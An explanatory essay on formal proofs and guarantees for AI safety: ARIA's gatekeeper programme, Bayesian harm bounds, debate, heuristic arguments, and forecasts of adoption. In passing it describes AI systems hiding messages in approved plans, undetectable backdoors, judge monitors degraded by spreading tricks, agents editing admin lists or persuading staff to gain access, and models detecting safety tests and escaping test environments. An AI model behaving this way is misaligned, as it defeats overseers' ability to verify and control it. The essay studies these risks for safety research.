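The AI can remain a black box. For example, it might propose a schedule for a power grid, and a gatekeeper would run the schedule only if the verifier approved it.

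One kind of proof uses a danger score. Suppose a formula gives every state of the grid a score of at least 0, and every blackout a score of at least 1. Suppose also that, from any state, the score never rises on average in the next step. Then the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most the starting score. If the grid starts at 0.01, the probability is at most 1%. A 5% chance of a blackout would make the average score at least 0.05, but the average can't exceed 0.01.

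Mathematicians call such a formula a supermartingale certificate. A neural network can search for one, and a much simpler program can check it, so nobody has to trust the network. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on these certificates as active.

A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for possible errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but only about 37% when ε is one in a thousand.

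"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications have a similar scale, whose top level would encode everything humans might want in every context.

### The British programme

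ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple designed the programme and is now its technical adviser. In 2024 he planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

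The programme has since changed direction for two reasons, according to Ammann's revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026). AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he came to expect that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon appear anyway.

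ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software is much easier to model than a power grid, and there is a strong precedent. HACMS, an American military programme, showed that formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) could withstand sustained attack on real machines, including a helicopter. But most of this work would prove properties of what an AI produces rather than of the AI itself. A verified firewall is equally secure whether a person or a misaligned model wrote it, and the proof doesn't make the model any safer to use for other tasks.

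### Objections to the world model and the specification

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs apply only to a simplified model of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could verify that the onboard software matched its design but not that the craft would land safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly.

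*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. When designers are unsure, they can widen the range of outcomes the model allows, which makes the guarantee more reliable but also makes the gatekeeper reject more plans. The response admits that a biosecurity filter based on this principle would block some helpful gene therapies.

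The designers can also limit how far ahead the model must predict by adding a monitor that switches the running system to a simpler backup when observations don't match the model. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still recover after the next step or two. This works for a machine with a safe fallback, such as a robot that can stop. It is less useful when the harm, such as a leaked secret, is irreversible or goes unnoticed for months.

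Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might predict people well using a model that no human can audit. The AI also needs only one harmful plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out all of them.

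Writing the specification may be harder still. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that automatic translations of instructions into formal logic usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation would give false assurance. The survey also cites a study in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

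The co-author responds by proposing that engineers specify much less. They would list states that a system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, instead of trying to encode human values. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that this makes the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, since chatbots and general assistants are the AI systems most people use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and refine them as conditions change. So far this is a research vision supported by partial results.

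A further objection is that a clever AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes every check. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only submit that plan or decline to answer, so its response conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. Practical problems usually have many acceptable solutions, so designers would probably have to settle for limiting the number of bits the AI can convey.

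### Bounds from a cautious predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the handwritten world model with a large set of theories about how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive. Before an agent acts, a guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though that theory is unknown.

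Suppose three theories remain, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 30% | 0.027 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 3.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory with the largest product, B, and use its estimate of 30%, so their guardrail blocks the action.

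They prove that, with i.i.d. data, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance of harm. As data accumulate, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If C were the true theory, the chance of harm would be 90%, and the estimate of 30% would be far too low.

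An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. A second bound doesn't require i.i.d. data. It relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the prior was 1% and δ is 5%, then with 95% confidence the true theory's probability never falls below 0.05%. The guardrail can therefore use the most pessimistic theory above that threshold, which here is C. This is safer, but a single far-fetched theory can block a useful action. Users also have to guess the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

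Both bounds require the true theory to be in the set and the probabilities to be accurate. Computing the probabilities exactly usually takes too much computing power, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The designers need data about harm, though not a formal definition of it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that data to future work. Their one experiment used a simulated slot-machine problem in which some choices cause an "explosion".

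Yoshua Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities for statements in ordinary language. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026), argues that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also make coordinated deception harder.

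In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. But training searches in particular directions rather than picking predictors at random, so it could favour a rare kind. The 2026 guarantees also cover only the predictor, so any agent built around it would need a separate guarantee.

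### Debate as an interactive proof

Debate is a way to supervise AI on questions that people can't answer themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. They drew on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover.

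Suppose a model claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position. No judge could examine every line of play, but if that model plays White and a second model plays Black, the judge only has to check who wins one game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. In theory, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, meaning any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. However, the honest side might need an impossibly large amount of computing to play perfectly.

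In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this requirement for questions that a known procedure can answer in a feasible number of steps. Some of the steps can be human judgements, such as whether a document supports a statement. They called the method doubly-efficient debate, because both the judge and the honest debater can do their part efficiently. A simple version, for a procedure with a million steps, works like this:

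1. Model A runs the procedure and reports the answer, along with the state of the calculation halfway through.
2. Model B runs it too. If B gets a different answer, it indicates which half contains the first mistake.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half. After about 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

A wrong answer has to include a wrong step, so an honest B can always expose it. If A is right, B's challenge fails. Each model does roughly as much work as running the procedure takes, while the judge checks one step instead of a million. When people's judgements are uncertain, the theorem also requires that small changes in the probabilities of those judgements don't change the final answer much.

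### Obfuscated arguments

Many important questions have no agreed procedure, so the debaters must invent their own arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem that can result. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

Suppose model A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Model B can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. If the rules require B to point to a false assertion, B has to guess which one is false and will usually lose, even though it is right that the number isn't prime.

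In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate and proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, B could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate.

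The theorem assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates barely affect the main conclusion. The argument about prime numbers isn't stable. If the number were prime, the correct probability for every range would be 100%. An estimate of 99.9% is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, but 1,000 such errors are enough to reverse the conclusion. An honest prover would therefore have to find a different argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence. Nobody has shown that the most important AI safety questions have stable arguments, or that models could find them.

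### Experiments on debate

Experiments have tested whether ordinary debates help judges, usually by having someone answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. The results are mixed:

- In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.
- In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate each other over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
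- In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without any debate. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.
- Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested models on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but it beat letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

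The debaters in these studies argued freely instead of following the protocols in the theorems. The studies are therefore evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but they are not evidence that the theorems' assumptions hold for real models.

A theorem about the best strategy also doesn't ensure that training will find it. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute outlined what a full safety argument based on debate would need. The system must be good at the debate game, success in the game must imply that the system is mostly honest, and it must not become much less honest in use. The setting must tolerate some errors, which excludes tasks where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

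### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is working on rare catastrophic failures. Its researchers doubt that anyone will be able to prove much about large neural networks, so they hope to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights using what they call heuristic arguments, which can be revised when someone notices a new consideration.

The method starts by assuming that events are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. The first estimate of the danger is one in a trillion. If someone then finds that the second signal is active in half the cases where the first is, the estimate rises to one in two million. Random testing would be very unlikely to reveal either rate, but an analysis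 of the weights might. Unlike a proof, though, the estimate can be far too low if someone overlooks a connection.

ARC's researchers have tried to give this a theoretical basis. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, but they did not find an algorithm with all of them. Neyman later proposed a "no-coincidence" conjecture, roughly that when a computation has a property too striking to be due to chance, there is usually a short explanation that a program can check. If the conjecture is false, some dangerous behaviour may have no explanation short enough to find.

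The experiments so far use very small models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would produce a particular word fragment when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Two approaches beat ordinary random sampling. The better one searched for inputs likely to produce the fragment, then corrected for the bias from searching. The other, closer to ARC's long-term aim, extrapolated from the pattern of values inside the model.

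In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its researchers have achieved this for some wide networks with random weights. They calculate how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that a calculation based on randomness misses. In early 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a challenge for researchers. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. ARC could not fully explain how it does this, and leading language models have billions of times as many parameters.

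### Impossibility results

Some theorems show that certain guarantees can't exist. For example, in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They proved that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The result doesn't imply that honest training produces such backdoors or that they can't be removed. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to remove backdoors from some kinds of model without detecting them first.

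An older result, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever produce a forbidden output. The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle all programs and always give an answer. A gatekeeper can reject anything it can't verify, and engineers can write programs in a form that makes verification easier. The seL4 microkernel, for example, has been verified. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, similarly argues that no fixed set of filters can catch every prohibited request, though updating the filters can still make attacks harder.

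In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no method of training on human ratings, the usual way to align language models, can simultaneously represent a large and diverse population, resist a wide range of attacks and remain computationally feasible. In their analysis, the computation required doubles with every additional feature of the context. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about a quadrillion contexts.

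The problem becomes exponentially hard when a method must handle not only a diverse population but also huge numbers of contexts and attacks that have little in common. Diversity alone doesn't make it this hard, because Sahoo and colleagues define representativeness by the population's average rating. However large the population is, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate its average rating of one fixed system to within one point on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence. If only three of the 50 features affected the right answer to a question, there would be eight cases to learn and 19,600 possible sets of three features to search.

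Sahoo and colleagues suggest similar ways around their result. A developer could aim to respect about 30 core values, such as basic human rights, instead of every cultural preference, or defend against plausible attacks instead of all conceivable ones. Both would make the problem easier, but someone would have to decide which values and attacks to leave out.

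## What the historical record predicts for alignment guarantees

If the six earlier cases are a guide, organisations will adopt proofs about the software around an AI model, such as the program that decides which files it can open. Debate and cautious prediction may become useful training methods, though nobody will rely on their theorems. A proof that a general-purpose assistant is safe will probably go unused in practice.

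The table applies the five conditions for adoption to each proposal. The entries are judgements, and the conditions themselves come from only six cases.

| Proposal | Designer controls the assumptions | Limits what people care about | No cheaper measurement | Bearable cost | Powerful demand | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software around a model | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Increasingly | Partly | Adopted for its guarantee |
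| Gatekeepers for narrow physical systems | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Adopted in a few regulated industries |
| Certificates for safety judges | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Little used |
| Debate | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown | No | A training method without its proof |
| Cautious predictor | No | Yes | Partly | Unknown | No | A training method without its proof |
| Heuristic arguments | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No | On paper, or a testing tool |
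| Safety proof for a general assistant | No | Yes, if anyone could state it | Yes | Unknown | Partly | On paper |

### A judge's certificate and a program's access rights

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work with its files. A judge model checks the agent's replies and blocks harmful ones, and an ordinary program controls which files the agent can open. The company has one guarantee for the judge model and another for the program.

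The judge is certified to err on at most 5% of cases. When the company collected the data for the certificate, 1% of prompts used a particular trick. The judge errs on 40% of those prompts and on 2% of the rest, so its overall error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. Then the trick spreads online and appears in 30% of prompts. The judge itself hasn't changed, but its error rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%.

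The certificate also stops applying if the company changes the agent. Lamb and colleagues count even a new decoding procedure (how the model picks each word) as a change. A company that updates its model monthly would need newly labelled data each time.

Under the access program's rule, the agent can open a file only if the employee it works for owns the file, belongs to a team that shares it, or is an administrator. A proof goes through every path in the code that ends in "allow" and shows that one of these three conditions must be true. If the program reused saved answers to save time, the engineers would discover the bug when the proof failed on that path, because the employee might have left the team since the answer was saved.

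Once the proof succeeds, it covers every possible request, so it still holds if the mix of prompts changes or the company installs a much more capable model. It assumes that the staff lists are right, the program receives the employee's true identity, and the agent has no other way to reach the files. Engineers can check these assumptions, but they can't control what prompts people will invent. The proof prevents only one kind of harm, so an agent with permission to read the payroll can still email it to the wrong person.

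Proofs like this are already in use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems as the parts of today's software that formal verification protects. Amazon Web Services has a verified authorization engine, but its proofs became so fragile as the code grew that they delayed deployments, according to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Donaldson is now working on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for serving language models.

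This forecast will look wrong if, by the end of 2029, no leading AI developer cites a machine-checked proof as a reason for letting its agents use sensitive systems. If regulators approve neural networks for aircraft or power grids based on simulations alone, there will be no demand for proofs about gatekeepers on physical systems either. Judge certificates would do better than forecast if a company published one for a judge it was using and renewed it after each update, instead of just counting the judge's errors on fresh labelled data.

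### Methods that may outlive their proofs

Debate resembles boosting. Its theorems assume conditions that a developer can't ensure, such as stable arguments for the questions that matter and a training process that finds the best strategy. But a developer can measure whether models trained by debate help judges reach correct answers, and would keep using debate if the models did.

Adam provides a good test of what users rely on. If someone found an error in the proof behind prover-estimator debate and developers kept using the method as before, that would show they had adopted it for its performance. The forecast would be wrong if they stopped using it, or if they routinely checked arguments for stability and refused to act on those that failed. It would also be wrong, more disappointingly, if debate did no better than simpler kinds of supervision and developers dropped it.

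The cautious predictor could lead developers to routinely act on a pessimistic estimate of harm instead of an average one. That is easy to build into a guardrail, even if a neural network only roughly approximates the probabilities that the theorem needs. How developers choose the level of caution will show whether they rely on the theorem. Privacy engineers use a proof to calculate how much noise to add. If guardrail engineers use the theorem to calculate the level of caution, the forecast is wrong. More likely, they will adjust the level until the guardrail stops blocking too much useful work.

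Heuristic arguments are further from practical use, because nobody can yet explain some networks with only a few hundred parameters. They may still produce better estimates of rare failures than random testing does. If a developer delayed a release because of an estimate calculated from the model's weights, that would be strong evidence against the forecast in the table.

For general assistants, the obstacle is stating the theorem to be proved. The best evidence against this forecast would be a formal definition of unacceptable behaviour that rival developers accepted and a regulator wrote into a rule. A proof based on a definition that only its inventors used would not be enough.

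### How far the cost of proof has fallen

The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that formal proof used to take a great deal of work, and AI has changed that. Donaldson reports that the seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. When the team added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that real programs keep changing and that verifying a changed program is no easier than verifying the original.

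Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, and a colleague in the field advised him to leave it if he wanted impact. He moved to fuzzing, which feeds random inputs to a program to find bugs. Fuzzing gives no guarantees, but it worked on programs with millions of lines, and developers fixed the bugs he found. Formal methods were not among the six cases, but here too most users preferred a useful test to a proof that took a lot of work.

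This is changing quickly in mathematics. A human team took more than six years to write a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem (Knies, *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*). That theorem is only the first major step in the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In October 2026 the company Axiom published a computer-checked proof of the whole classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directing dozens of AI agents finished it in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of code. The proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places.

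Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took even less time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete computer-checked proof that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard held a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second run in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens. These agents had a head start because the researchers gave them the main intermediate statements, the definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the first run.

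The proofs probably cost a modest amount for work on this scale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the six billion output tokens of the first Fermat proof would cost $240,000, and the two billion of the second would cost $80,000. The text the agents read would add to both figures.

The 1979 objection is much weaker if agents can repair a proof overnight whenever the code changes. This is nearly practical for ordinary software, but not yet. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), on building data systems with AI, reports from preliminary experience that powerful models such as GPT-6 Astra can write the necessary proofs without great difficulty, but that this is still expensive. It recommends searching for counterexamples first, to avoid paying for an attempt to prove a faulty program correct.

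*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) warns that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. It proposes machine checking, which it calls essential once AI writes software faster than people can review it. People would still have to read the theorem statement and decide whether it is what they wanted.

### Cheap proofs of what?

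For Fermat's Last Theorem, it was easy to check that the agents had proved the right statement. The theorem fits on one line, Lean's mathematical library already contained a formal version, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that version. Nobody can do the same check for alignment, because there is no agreed statement to check against.

AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a system whose agents write formal specifications for system software without human help, so that another program can search for errors. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents prove system designs correct, points out that attempting a proof can expose weaknesses in the property being proved. Both deal with systems that engineers have already designed, so the agents can work from code or a design. They would have no equivalent source for specifying what a chatbot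 should never say to a lonely teenager.

A theorem can guarantee that a quantity stays below a limit only if someone has specified both, and AI developers are still far from doing so in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

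Privacy also once lacked an achievable definition. Differential privacy arrived 29 years after Dalenius's unachievable one, so the lack of a definition of alignment in 2026 doesn't show that none is possible. But differential privacy succeeded by guaranteeing less than Dalenius's definition required. Alignment guarantees may also have to be narrower, with properties such as "the agent never sends customer records outside the company" in place of "the agent does no harm". Engineers could prove many of these properties about the software around the model, where adoption is already forecast.

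AI might lead to a better definition sooner, since it now produces new mathematics, including work on the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from a definition, so people would still have to agree that the definition covers the harms they care about.

### Unreliable tests and new laws

Practitioners chose held-out data over PAC-Bayes bounds because testing was easy and good enough. Testing may not be good enough for models that recognise tests. According to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, passing many tests may reveal little about how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

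This makes only some proofs more attractive. A certificate for a judge relies on samples of the monitored model's output, so it is as unreliable as an ordinary test if the model behaves differently in use. A proof about access rights avoids this problem because it doesn't use samples of behaviour. Developers may also keep using imperfect tests, as sellers of image classifiers did when the alternative was a less accurate product.

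Legislation could create the demand that most proposals for alignment guarantees lack. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. None of these headings calls for proof. The essay attributes safety largely to careful work by developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

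Other proposals favour tests and documents too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks. In a June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers also show how they have reduced a defined set of catastrophic risks, and that they answer to an agency with the power to act. A proof that an agent can't leave its sandbox could be part of that evidence, but so could a report that several attempts to break out had failed.

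Whether regulation gives developers a reason to produce proofs will depend on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal for compulsory evaluation before release. The government centre evaluating a model could not block it, and the developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. Under a rule like that, developers would have little reason to pay for a proof. In Britain, the gaps in current law listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) include independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous systems. The first gap listed is a definition of the harms and the acceptable risks.

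The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because it believed the law forbade publishing tables from which someone could reconstruct people's records. The forecasts here would be too pessimistic if an AI law contained a similarly specific prohibition and an agency did not accept failed attacks as sufficient evidence of compliance.

### Whether the past cases are a fair comparison

Most of the earlier theorems cover narrow properties of systems that take no actions of their own. A decision tree can't interfere with the assumptions of the boosting theorem, and census noise can't affect which tables the Bureau publishes. A capable AI agent, however, can affect the assumptions behind its own guarantee. It might edit the list of administrators, find a bug in the verifier or persuade an employee to grant it access. The Commons committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test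 environments and bypassed safeguards.

Cryptography is the closest precedent for alignment guarantees, because its theorems assume an intelligent adversary. *Machine Learning and Cryptography*, an MIT research project, argues from this history that cryptography offers "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms". The playbook has worked for private lookups and secure aggregation, where the untrusted party is the server. An untrusted model could take the server's place, with verified software limiting what it can do.

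The historical precedent is weaker for guarantees about the model's own judgement. Cryptographers can define a successful attack exactly, such as learning one bit of a secret message. They also rely on computational problems that many people have tried and failed to solve, and alignment has no comparable problem to build on. Even in cryptography, a proof about an algorithm doesn't protect a company whose staff leave the keys unprotected, and a capable agent would have many chances to look for them.

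The comparison is therefore a better guide to whether alignment guarantees will be adopted than to whether they will make systems safe. The people deciding whether to pay for a proof are still managers, engineers and regulators, and they face much the same choices as they did over privacy or aircraft software, but they can be less sure what they will get for their money. For example, a company could verify its access program perfectly and still lose its payroll data to an agent that persuaded an administrator to open the file.
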